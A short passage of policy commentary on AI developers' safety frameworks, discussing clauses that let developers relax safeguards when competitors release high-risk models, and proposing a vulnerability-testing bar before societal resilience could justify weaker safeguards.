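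Developers have been more explicit about competition. OpenAI's 2025 version of the framework let it adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones, provided that it said so publicly and the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic's 2024 policy, since replaced, contained a similar clause. Neither clause concerns how well the public can defend itself.

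No developer appears to have cited its own defence spending as grounds for weaker safeguards. A developer that wanted to justify them by society's greater resilience should first have to repeat its attack tests on systems like those its weakest potential victims use, with only the patches those victims have installed. Even a developer that had paid for a billion dollars of scanning would fail that test if maintainers had not yet fixed the flaws the scanning found.
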